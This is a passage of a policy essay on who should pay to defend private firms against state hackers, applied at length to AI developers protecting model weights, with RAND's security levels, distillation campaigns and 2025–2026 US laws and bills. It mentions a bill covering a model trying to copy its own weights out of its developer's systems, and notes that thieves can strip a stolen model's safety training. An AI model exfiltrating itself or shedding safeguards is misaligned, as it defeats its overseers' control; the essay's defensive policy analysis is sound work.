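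Some attacks fall on both sides of the line. NotPetya entered Merck's network through a trusted software update, which a firm meeting ordinary security standards would not have caught. It then spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier and partly by stealing passwords from memory, which let it infect even updated machines. A threat-level rule can make the government responsible for the update and the firm responsible for the unpatched flaw, but it cannot easily divide Merck's $1.4bn loss between them.

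### Judging by contract

The Pentagon already has a full system for securing private companies in the defence industrial base against foreign states. These companies accept the rules as a condition of doing business, so the government does not need a new law or court order each time.

A company that will handle classified information needs a facility clearance, and a government agency or a contractor that already has clearance must sponsor it. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then checks who owns and controls the company. If the owners are foreign, the agency may require arrangements that keep them away from classified work. Senior managers and staff who see classified information need personal clearances, and the government pays for the background checks. The company must also watch for employees who might leak or spy, and report suspicious approaches from foreigners.

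**Inspections.** The same agency visits cleared companies and rates their security. A company that fails badly and doesn't improve can lose its clearance and the contracts that depend on it.

**Certification.** Many contractors never see a classified document but hold sensitive drawings or specifications. Since the end of 2017 the Pentagon has held them to 110 security requirements, but it has mostly taken their word that they comply. Its inspector general found in 2019 that the contractors he audited had not consistently met the requirements. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification adds checks at three levels.

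| Level | Information the company handles | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information | 110 | An independent assessor every three years, or the company itself for some contracts |
| 3 | Sensitive information that the most capable attackers are likely to want | The same 110 and 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

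The Pentagon began putting these checks into contracts in November 2025 and planned to phase them in over three years. The third level adds requirements for defending against patient, well-funded attackers, so it applies the threat-level rule within a contract.

**Reporting and help.** A contractor that holds sensitive information must report an intrusion to the Pentagon within 72 hours, keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give investigators access on request. This makes it harder for a careless victim to withhold the evidence. In return, the NSA offers companies with Pentagon contracts free services, which include blocking connections to known malicious addresses, scanning internet-facing systems for weaknesses and sending threat intelligence. The White House's 2023 strategy cited the NSA's centre for this work and the Pentagon's own information exchange as useful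 ways to share warnings directly with companies. None of these services requires NSA staff to run a contractor's network.

The system has not made contractors safe. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft, including Boeing's C-17 transport plane. That theft came before certification, which is still too new to judge. Clearances also help less than they might. A British security firm told Carr that cleared staff in private companies often cannot act on a secret warning without revealing the secret.

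The contract rule's main limit is that it covers only companies that do business with the government. A pipeline that supplies drivers may sell nothing to the Pentagon. Companies that dislike the rules can turn down the work, and small suppliers may do so if certification costs more than the contract is worth. But the government buys a lot of ordinary software, so it could use contracts to improve products that the public also uses. Requiring better login security or free logs in a federal cloud contract would probably help the provider's other customers too.

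### The rules applied to the five cases

| Case | By attacker | By consequence | By task | By level of threat | By contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | Government, but only after the damage | Mostly Sony | Sony protects; government punishes North Korea | Sony for unmonitored devices; government for new malware | No contract |
| Colonial Pipeline | Colonial, despite the fuel shortage | Government sets rules | Colonial protects; FBI pursues the gang | Colonial, for the old account | No contract |
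| NotPetya | Government, eight months late | Government, though a list would have missed M.E.Doc | Merck protects; governments name and penalise Russia | Government for the update; Merck for part of the spread | No relevant contract |
| Volt Typhoon | Government, after years of access | Government sets rules | Utilities evict the hackers; FBI cleans the routers | Utilities for old equipment; government for the rest | Only companies with defence contracts |
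| Hugging Face | No answer | Mostly Hugging Face, on the harm known so far | Hugging Face protects; law enforcement investigates OpenAI's role | Unclear, since the attack used both a zero-day and stolen credentials | No contract |

The attacker rule does worst. It gives no answer for Hugging Face and a late answer for three others. Its answer for Colonial is odd, because it would leave the company to defend the East Coast's fuel supply just because the attackers wanted money. The contract rule gives sensible answers but covers few of these companies. The other three rules each answer part of the question.

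The attack on Sony is the hardest case for the consequence rule, since an attack on free expression can look like a national matter even if the losses are private. The task rule works better here because it separates punishing the attacker from protecting the firm.

### The American strategies of 2023 and 2026

In 2023 the Biden White House announced that it would ask more of the "most capable and best-positioned actors" in the public and private sectors. It argued that individuals, small businesses and local governments carried too much of the burden, and that one person's outdated password or careless click should not affect national security. It also admitted that voluntary measures had produced inadequate and inconsistent results in critical infrastructure, so it wanted minimum requirements, and new powers from Congress where agencies lacked the authority to set them. Its strategy mainly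 combined the task rule with the consequence rule. It also covered companies in the position of OpenAI and M.E.Doc better than most versions do, because it assigned duties to technology providers as well as to victims.

The Trump administration replaced it in March 2026 with a much shorter document, the White House's *President Trump’s Cyber Strategy for America* (2026). Its first aim is that companies should not have to "fend off sophisticated military, intelligence, and criminal adversaries in cyberspace alone". This resembles the attacker rule but covers criminals as well as states, and it promises companies help rather than taking over their defence. The strategy calls for a fair distribution of cost and responsibility, but that sentence is about the United States and its allies and does not settle how much a pipeline owner should pay. It also warns against regulation that reduces cyber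 defence to "a costly checklist".

Cairncross explained the change at an industry forum that month, saying the administration did not want to "push a compliance checklist on industry and essentially blameshift", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Prioritizes Protection Against ‘Foreign Adversaries’* (2026). But he said the same day that critical infrastructure "is defended by the private sector", according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross Highlights Next Steps for National Cyber Strategy*. He promised trial programmes with individual states, starting with water in Texas, beef in South Dakota and rural hospitals.

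Companies defend their own networks under both the Biden and Trump strategies, but the two administrations differ in how they try to make companies do it well. The Biden administration relied more on compulsory standards, while the Trump administration prefers lighter rules, cooperation and more aggressive action against attackers. *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy*, from the higher-education technology association EDUCAUSE, finds no new regulatory duties for universities in the 2026 documents.

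It is unclear how far the new approach will go. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six parts resembles earlier policy, and that the promised action plan was not released with it. The Cipher Brief's *Trump’s Cyber Strategy Is a Strong Playbook*, an opinion article that welcomes much of the strategy, criticizes it for not naming Russia or China as adversaries or mentioning Volt Typhoon. The government had also cancelled the advisory council where officials met infrastructure companies as a group.

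*Resilience Without Capacity* (Humpal, Noyes and Valentine 2026) makes a more serious objection. It supports the strategy's emphasis on recovery and on confronting attackers, but argues that the strategy depends on government capabilities that the administration is cutting. These cuts do more harm to a strategy based on cooperation than to one based on regulation. A pipeline company can follow a written standard with little help from CISA, but cooperation requires CISA staff, some of whom have left. The government has also lost the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration wanted Congress to write into law, and with it one way to learn whether companies that face lighter rules are taking reasonable care.

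### The British approach

Carr found that the early British strategies, from 2009 and 2011, divided duties between government and companies no more clearly than the American ones. In them, the government described security as everybody's job and expected companies to share information and resources with it. She saw less faith in the superiority of private companies there than in the American documents.

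Britain has since settled more of it by law. Regulations from 2018 require operators of essential services, such as energy, water, transport and hospitals, to take appropriate and proportionate security measures and report serious incidents, with fines of up to £17m. As with American pipelines, these duties depend on what service the operator provides, not on who attacks it. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend them to large data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. This would cover some of the suppliers that a list of essential services misses.

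Britain uses the other rules too. The NCSC sends free warnings to any British organisation that signs up, not only to defence suppliers. The government requires many of its suppliers to hold a basic certificate called Cyber Essentials, which covers five simple controls. The Bank of England has large financial firms hire testers who imitate real attackers, including states, which means it expects those firms to prepare for threats well above ordinary crime.

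This gives British companies more definite obligations than most American ones have, though they are not necessarily more secure. Jaguar Land Rover, where an attack stopped production in 2025, was large enough to be a national concern, but the 2018 regulations did not cover carmakers.

### Combining the rules

The cases support a combination in which each rule settles a different question.

1. Every company should take ordinary care, whoever is attacking it.
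2. The likely consequences of a breach decide which companies must meet a higher standard, and regulators should set that standard before an attack.
3. The standard describes methods of attack, such as stolen passwords or zero-days, and never depends on proving who used them.
4. The government pays for precautions beyond the standard when they are worth it to society but not to the company. A contract gives it the right to check the work.
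5. Companies protect, detect and repair. Governments pursue and deter, and clean up equipment that its owners cannot or will not fix.
6. The attacker's identity decides only how the government responds.

Under this arrangement, Colonial would have had to look for unused accounts before 2021. A utility facing Volt Typhoon would pay for patches and new routers itself, but could seek public money to rehearse running its plant by hand for weeks. Sony would get no public help with its network, though the sanctions on North Korea would still make sense. A small water utility that could not meet the minimum would need direct help with staff or money.

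The arrangement still needs a rule for companies that endanger others. OpenAI's tests put Hugging Face at risk, so both companies should have had a duty to take care. Negligence law might supply that duty, but courts decide such cases years later. A direct rule for anyone who runs dangerous tests, or sells software that thousands of companies must install, would work sooner.

Software suppliers are the weakest part of the scheme. Ukraine could have regulated the maker of M.E.Doc, the program that one of Merck's offices needed to file its taxes, but the United States, where Merck is based, could not. American regulators could only have required Merck to prepare for the program's failure.

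## How far the argument holds for AI developers

OpenAI's tests endangered another company, but OpenAI and its rivals are also targets, because a foreign state might want to steal the weights of their models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, examines how developers could prevent such theft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies.

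### Why stolen weights are different

A country that steals the drawings of a transport plane still has to build the plane, but one that steals a model's weights needs only chips to run the model on and a description of its structure. Nevo and colleagues think the thief might be able to work out the structure from the weights. They estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Training cost a reported $78m for GPT-4 and nearly $200m for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief avoids both that cost and the research that came before it.

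A developer also cannot cancel stolen model weights the way Microsoft cancelled the key that Storm-0558 stole, or the way banks cancel stolen cards. The weights run on any suitable computer without contacting the developer, and the thief can make unlimited copies. A company cannot get stolen emails back either, but emails go out of date and cannot perform tasks as a model can.

Whoever steals a model's weights can also escape the developer's safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can close the account of a customer who keeps making them. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, points out that a thief can remove the safety training. Thieves would also run the model on their own computers, where the developer has no account to close. Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American AI companies to have the option of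 SL5, the highest of five security levels for weights, within three years.

These differences matter only for some models. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, so guarding their own copy would achieve nothing. Nevo and colleagues add that the right level of protection depends on whether a model could threaten national security and whether comparable abilities are already available elsewhere.

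### Distillation

A competitor can copy part of what a model does without access to its weights. In a method called distillation, it sends the model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them.

| | Theft of weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs | A way into the developer's systems, or a helper inside | Accounts on the developer's ordinary service |
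| What the attacker gets | The whole model | A different model with some of the same abilities |
| How the developer can stop it | Block the copying before it finishes | Spot the accounts and close them |
| What prevention costs customers | Little, because customers never handle the weights | More, because limits on suspicious use also affect honest customers |

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six AI firms based in China of distilling American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Townsend explains in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) that the aim is to capture a model's outputs and understand how it reasons before training another model. The accusation alone does not show that the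 Chinese government directed these campaigns, so they may fall outside the argument about foreign states.

A distillation campaign reaches the developer as a stream of customer requests, without anyone breaking into a network. Only the developer can see all the requests or close the accounts. Government agencies can help by telling several developers about the same campaign or by imposing sanctions on the firms behind it, but they cannot detect a campaign themselves without reading customers' messages. The government therefore has a smaller role in defending against distillation than against theft by a foreign intelligence service.

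Distillation could still make theft less worthwhile. If a rival can get most of a model's abilities by asking it questions, it has less reason to spend years breaking in for the weights. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, doubts that distillation will always be enough and expects some attackers to want the original model. He wrote in early 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 still trailed OpenAI's best models on various tests, even if it had learned from an OpenAI model.

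### RAND's attackers and security levels

Nevo and colleagues classify attacks by the resources behind them, in five categories of "operational capacity" that range from amateurs to the highest-priority projects of the most capable states.

| Category | People and time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited skills, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists |
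| OC2 | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider who already has access | Up to $1m for the professionals | Criminal gangs, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10m | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with methods years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1bn | The most capable states, a handful of times |

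A low-budget, careless operation by a state would fall into one of the lower categories. Like the threat-level rule, the scale therefore lets a developer choose which operations to prepare for without knowing who will attack. Operations in the top two categories also draw on state powers, such as legal protection for the attackers and access to communications networks.

Each security level is the protection that would probably defeat the category with the same number. SL3 should therefore defeat criminal gangs and most insiders, and SL4 should defeat most ordinary operations by foreign intelligence agencies. The definition of SL5 is more cautious. It describes a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top operations. Nevo and colleagues suggest these measures, among many others, and each level includes everything in the levels below it:

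| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few central systems, which staff use through restricted software | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave | A completely separate network, except for models in public use |
| Staff | Few people with access, approval by more than one person, and a programme to spot insiders | No personal devices near the weights, and occasional tests of employees' integrity | Supervision of everyone who enters, and protection equal to that for top-secret material |
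| Suppliers | Security as good as the developer's own | Audited code on all hardware | Equipment and software made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which special chips keep data encrypted even while processing it, so an intruder who controlled the rest of the computer still could not read the weights.

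The gap between SL3 and SL4 consists largely of attacks that only states can manage. The experts put a criminal gang's chance of planting one of its people as an employee at an average technology company below 20 per cent. They put the chance at 40 to 60 per cent for an intelligence agency's ordinary operation and above 80 per cent for a top-priority one. But they thought a criminal gang would succeed at bribery about as often as an ordinary intelligence operation would.

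In 2024 Nevo and colleagues called SL5 "currently not possible". They thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop, until around 2029, and would probably need help from the national security agencies. In May 2025 Thiergart's group hoped to make SL5 possible by about 2028, though she also said the work ought to take one or two years.

The experts agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder the top operations. If the second group is right, government help would not make the weights safe either, and it might be best not to train some models until someone knows how to protect them.

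### How well developers protect weights now

Developers do not publish their security levels, so outsiders rely on estimates. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. This was her impression from dealing with the companies, and it is now more than a year old. If she was right, most of them could not reliably stop a capable criminal gang, let alone an intelligence agency.

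Recent break-ins by outsiders show weaknesses in other systems. Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a report by the American news site Vox, describes two. Ethical hackers, who look for weaknesses so they can report them, got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts within 72 hours. A start-up called Cathedral reached Anthropic's internal messaging system in less than 12 hours. Neither group is reported to have obtained weights, which companies can protect separately from staff accounts and messages. But the messages included information about models in development, which could help a spy decide whom or what to target next.

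Brundage thinks that companies do as much on security as they believe they can afford, and that this will not stop the most capable states. Some companies admit this and say they are improving gradually, while others do not aim to defend against such attackers. Anthropic's 2025 policy illustrates the first approach. The protections it required for its most capable models at the time did not have to withstand state programmes that targeted the company specifically, for example through novel methods or compromised insiders. Anthropic justified this by saying it expected further tests to confirm that those models would add little to what such states could already do. That justification depends on how dangerous the models were, so it would not apply to a sufficiently dangerous model.

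OpenAI has been spending more on security. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers onto its security infrastructure. OpenAI says it invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states. Outsiders can't determine the company's security level from either statement.

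### What is known about real attempts

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, according to Reuters. Nevo and colleagues counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the best models of its time. In 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared online for anyone to download. In 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. In both cases the developer had already handed the weights to outsiders, so neither shows whether a state could steal them from a data centre.

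A spy would also try hard to leave no trace. National security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public. So the short list of known thefts is weak evidence of how many there have been.

There is better evidence that people target AI companies' secrets in general. Thiergart cites an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design. OpenAI has warned its staff that competitors and state-sponsored agents might offer them money, eavesdrop in cafes or try to seduce them, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. In one training scenario, a stranger befriends an employee at a children's playground. Anthropic and Google have given similar warnings.

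In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi citizen, on suspicion of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) says that staff found the device on 30 September, about two days after someone installed it. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI used its own models to trace the device to the engineer and had no indication that he had taken model weights, source code or customer data.

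Prosecutors charged him with intercepting conversations, and he has pleaded not guilty. Officials presented the arrest as a national security matter, but in November prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors later told the court that investigators had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings on one of his devices and trade-secret material on his computer. The judge released him on a $1m bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to begin in January 2027, but his lawyers want to postpone it.

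Even if a jury convicts him, the case will be evidence about insiders, not about theft of weights by a state. But it fits the division of work by task, since the company found the device and identified a suspect, and the FBI made the arrest.

### Who would bear the loss

The argument for public responsibility starts from the claim that defence benefits people who do not pay for it. This is especially true of model weights. Colonial Pipeline lost sales while drivers went without petrol, but a developer whose weights a spy has copied can still sell the model. A foreign army that uses the copy for hacking or weapons research is not taking the developer's customers. Brundage adds that if the public never learns of a theft, the company may lose nothing while users and national security suffer. Developers will therefore tend to spend too little on protecting weights, like the pipeline company that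 declined the $15m control.

The loss to the public depends on how far ahead the stolen model is. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in the main contest over large language models. If a hostile state would have an equally good model of its own within a few months, stealing one saves it only that time. But a few months could matter a great deal in a war, and some abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, stay dangerous after better models appear.

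Thiergart has another answer for people who think China is catching up anyway. If two countries are close, each has more reason to sabotage the other's work, perhaps by corrupting a model or the data used to train it. The leading developer might not recover in time. Sabotage is a weaker reason for public help than theft, however, because a developer loses money when its models stop working and so has a strong commercial reason to prevent sabotage.

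Competition between developers makes protecting weights partly a weakest-link problem, which is a reason for a common standard. If three American companies have models of similar ability and only one moves from SL3 to SL4, the country gains very little protection, because a foreign state can target the other two instead.

### Whether a developer can protect weights alone

The second claim is that no private firm can be expected to withstand a foreign state. An AI developer is much better placed to do so than a water utility with a dozen employees. The developer employs some of the best engineers in the world, and Brundage expected training runs to cost more than Stuxnet, the operation that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme and reportedly cost about a billion dollars. A company with that much to spend on training can also afford guards and security engineers.

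Brundage argues that weights are also easier to protect than most secrets. An engineer can remember a training method and describe it to a new employer, but nobody can memorise a trillion numbers. Almost nobody needs to handle the weights either, since customers and most researchers only need the model's answers. A developer could therefore keep the weights in a secure system and control everything that goes in and out.

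Suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes. At the speed of the Colonial Pipeline thieves, who copied nearly 100 gigabytes in two hours, an intruder would need about 40 hours to take them all. If the hardware let only 10 gigabytes a day leave the data centre, enough for over a billion words of answers, the theft would take 200 days. But if ten data centres each held a copy, an intruder inside all of them could take a tenth from each and finish in 20 days. This is a good reason to keep all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems, as Nevo and colleagues advise. Some of their experts thought limits of this kind extremely useful and cheap, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate work.

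Brundage supports his case with two comparisons. Nobody has stolen and used a nuclear weapon, and the companies that issue the certificates behind secure websites routinely protect secret keys that would be worth billions to a thief. The first is an example of states guarding their own property at enormous expense, so it is little evidence of what a company could do. The second is closer, but an intruder can misuse a key without stealing it. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company, got its systems to sign hundreds of false certificates, and somebody used one to spy on people in Iran. Similarly, a spy inside an AI company might use a model through the company's own systems without removing the weights.

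Brundage wants governments to lead and companies to share the cost of research. He does not claim that each company can reach SL5 alone. Governments are needed to overcome only some of the obstacles to SL5.

| Obstacle | Who could remove it |
|---|---|
| Confidential computing does not yet work at the scale of the largest models | Chip makers, with shared or public research money |
| Strict security slows research while rivals carry on | A regulator that sets the same rule for everyone |
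| Chips and software come from many suppliers | The industry and government together, over several years |
| Foreign agents may apply for jobs | Developers, with information from intelligence agencies |
| The best attack methods are secret | Intelligence agencies |

The second obstacle is probably the most important one at the moment. Brundage says that a company could not sustain a security measure that halved its speed or drove its researchers to a competitor. He thinks few measures would be that disruptive alone, but that adopting all of them at once would be. Such a company could afford the security, but it would fall too far behind its competitors if it were the only one to adopt it. That is a reason for a rule that binds every developer.

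The government could not simply apply its own methods either. Both Brundage and Thiergart think AI companies cannot require a security clearance of everyone, because many of their key staff are not American citizens. Thiergart also thinks the clearance process is too slow, and that dividing secrets among separate teams, as government programmes do, would reduce productivity too much. Nevo and colleagues list several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Withstanding a foreign state's top operations may therefore be beyond the government acting alone, as it is beyond a developer acting alone.

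### What only intelligence agencies know

The third claim, applied to AI developers, is that they need information that only the government has. A developer that plans its defences from published attacks will underestimate its enemies. Nevo and colleagues describe cases in which states had used a new kind of attack for years or decades before anyone else discovered it. A company also cannot look up whether a job applicant has met foreign intelligence officers.

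This argument supports warnings, help with vetting, and tests by people who know how intelligence agencies attack. It does not apply to most of the measures in SL3, which come from public documents. A developer does not need a secret briefing to reduce the number of people who can copy its weights or to search its offices for hidden recorders. Intelligence agencies also do not always recognise the significance of what they see. The NSA, for example, saw the emails to Sony Pictures early on but missed their importance.

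A warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. The difficulty Carr heard about, using a secret warning without revealing it, would be worse at a company where many engineers cannot get clearance. The agencies might have to turn intelligence into plain instructions, such as "replace this component", without giving the reason, and companies would then have to trust the agencies.

### Should the maker of the hazard pay?

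Even if all three claims were true, there is a strong reply that does not depend on what the developer can do. The developer created the asset, profits from it and chose how quickly to build it. A chemical company pays for the tanks that hold its poisons, even though the neighbours benefit from tanks that do not leak. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should pay to keep its weights from people who would misuse them.

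Making the developer pay for security also affects which models get built. Suppose a model would earn its developer $500m after all other costs, and protecting it properly would cost $600m. A developer that has to pay will wait until protection is cheaper, or will not build the model. If taxpayers pay, the developer builds it now, and the country spends $600m to protect something worth $500m to its owner. That would be worthwhile only if the model's benefits to other people, minus any harm, exceeded $100m. Subsidizing a pipeline's security has much less effect on what gets built, since the pipeline already exists and the country needs it.

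Some evidence supports the part of the reply about pace. Five people told The Indian Express that staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote of AI leaders, "It is more important to them to move fast than to be secure." OpenAI disputes this account, and former employees may have grievances. But a company that puts speed ahead of security is partly responsible for its exposure to spies.

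The pace is not entirely the companies' choice, however. When the US Department of Justice announced the arrest at OpenAI, the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that "winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". A government that urges companies to race, and hopes to benefit from the result, is partly responsible for the risks. It could meet that responsibility by paying part of the cost of defending the companies or by giving every developer the same permission to slow down.

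Even if the law made a developer pay the full cost of SL5, the developer could not do all the work itself, because it would still lack secret intelligence and chips that do not exist yet. American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by dividing the burden. The owners of nuclear power stations must pay for armed guards, but since 1967 the rules have not required them to design their plants to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States.

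Holding developers liable after a theft would be a poor way to make them pay, since the damage could exceed what any company owns and nobody may notice it happened. A standard that inspectors check in advance avoids both problems. It would also let the government charge developers for the inspections.

### Which claims hold

The claim about benefits to others holds for unpublished models with dangerous abilities that foreign states do not already have, but not for every AI company or model. It weakens as other developers catch up.

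The claim that a company cannot withstand a foreign state holds for the operations that SL5 is meant to defeat, at least until the end of this decade by RAND's estimate. It does not hold for SL3, which has to withstand the criminals and insiders that any valuable company faces. The claim is harder to judge for SL4. Thiergart thinks developers can reach that level without the joint effort that SL5 needs, but those that reach it before their rivals may incur heavy costs.

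The claim about secret intelligence holds for warnings, vetting and knowledge of unpublished attacks. Developers can build most of the defences without it.

The reply about the maker of the hazard does not refute these claims, but it changes who should pay. On that view, the developer should pay for SL3, and probably for most of SL4, because it chose to build something that foreign intelligence agencies would want. The fact that nobody can yet provide SL5 does not excuse a developer that has not reached SL3.

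## Dividing the work of protecting model weights

American AI developers have had an official offer of help with protecting their weights since 5 June 2026. On that day President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which deals mainly with how the military and the intelligence agencies should use AI. Paragraph 4(c) gives the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI, including against distillation. The partnerships may include:

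- intelligence about threats
- joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find their weaknesses
- help with vetting staff
- security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone"
- better physical security and cybersecurity for data centres
- technical support like that given to the defence industrial base

Developers cannot easily get some of the government's help elsewhere, especially the intelligence and the vetting. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a law firm's summary, describes the partnerships as voluntary, like the clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity that Trump had proposed in an order three days earlier. The offer does not settle who pays for the help, which depends on money from Congress. A developer that asks for help and gets none has no right to sue for it.

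### After the deadline

The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026. No agency seems to have announced a partnership under the paragraph by early December, though some partnerships may have begun in secret.

Agencies and developers were working together on other things. In August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA has a key role in a new voluntary programme for testing AI models, but the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. Earlier that month, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described secret safety measures that the White House was developing with companies, while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" approach to AI. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of this work protects weights.

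A more public example came at the end of November, when Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack encryption standards meant to keep data private for decades, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. The attack would need an impractical amount of computing power. Two days later, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on recent discoveries of this kind by American developers. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies had assessed the discoveries with the companies and found no immediate and widespread threat.

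The episode suggests that the two sides can cooperate quickly when each has something the other lacks. It also shows that developers have secrets worth stealing besides model weights. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that thieves might take any new code-breaking methods the developers discover.

### What Congress has required

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) requires the NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft by hostile states. The section is part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence law, which took effect on 18 December 2025. The guidance must identify the weaknesses of advanced AI systems, the parts of the supply chain that would most help an adversary, and ways to detect and recover from attacks. Companies may help write it, but no developer has to follow it, and Congress set no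 deadline. The NSA may also issue it in classified form, which engineers without a clearance could not read.

The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), has more force. It requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it acquires, including the model weights, and to put those rules into its contracts with the companies that develop, store or host that AI. The rules must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering would do. The strictest should give protection similar to that of the government's own intelligence and military command systems. Where possible, the Pentagon must build on the certification scheme it already uses for contractors.

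Section 1513 therefore combines the contract rule with the consequence and threat-level rules. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefit of security against the harm of slowing AI development. Congress required a progress update by mid-June 2026 but set no deadline for the rules.

The section's main weakness is that it covers only AI the Pentagon acquires. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, argues that the real danger is the theft of internal models, which developers are still testing or use only for their own research. These are often a company's most capable models. According to Ya Libnan, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. The Pentagon's contracts won't cover a model that its developer never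 sells. They might still improve its protection indirectly, since a company is unlikely to run two separate security systems.

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656, 2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June 2026, would go further in one respect. A company that supplies a frontier model to the Pentagon would have to report any theft of weights, or credible evidence of an attempt, within 72 hours. The duty would cover every model the company develops, including those it does not release, and would also apply if a model tried to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. The Pentagon would have to tell Congress's armed services committees within a week.

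The bill would also require reports of spying by insiders, but only if they act for a foreign adversary. Weeks after OpenAI staff found the recording device, prosecutors still had no evidence that the arrested engineer was working for a foreign government. Unless the device also suggested an attempt to get the weights, OpenAI would have had to guess who was behind it before it knew whether to file a report. The attacker rule has the same weakness, and Congress could avoid it here by requiring reports of any insider spying.

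S. 4656 will lapse in January 2027 if the current Congress does not pass it. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, is hopeful about the next Congress. He thinks both parties might support a law that makes companies fix the security of their weights before they train more powerful models. The president could veto such a law, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Wiblin also considers it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights from American companies, though this is only a suspicion.

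### The White House measures

Most of the administration's other AI measures in 2026 concern what models might do to other people. Under an order of 2 June, developers can voluntarily let the government examine their strongest models up to 30 days before release, according to Buntz (2026), in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. In May, Trump nearly signed a version with a 90-day review, but he dropped it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks told him it would slow American companies in their competition with China. The order also directs CISA to help hospitals, banks and utilities get advanced security tools (Townhall, *Winning in AI Starts With Protecting America’s Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

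Reviews before release do little to stop theft, because a spy can steal the weights as soon as training ends, or an unfinished copy earlier. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models, and that nobody outside the administration could say which models the framework covered.

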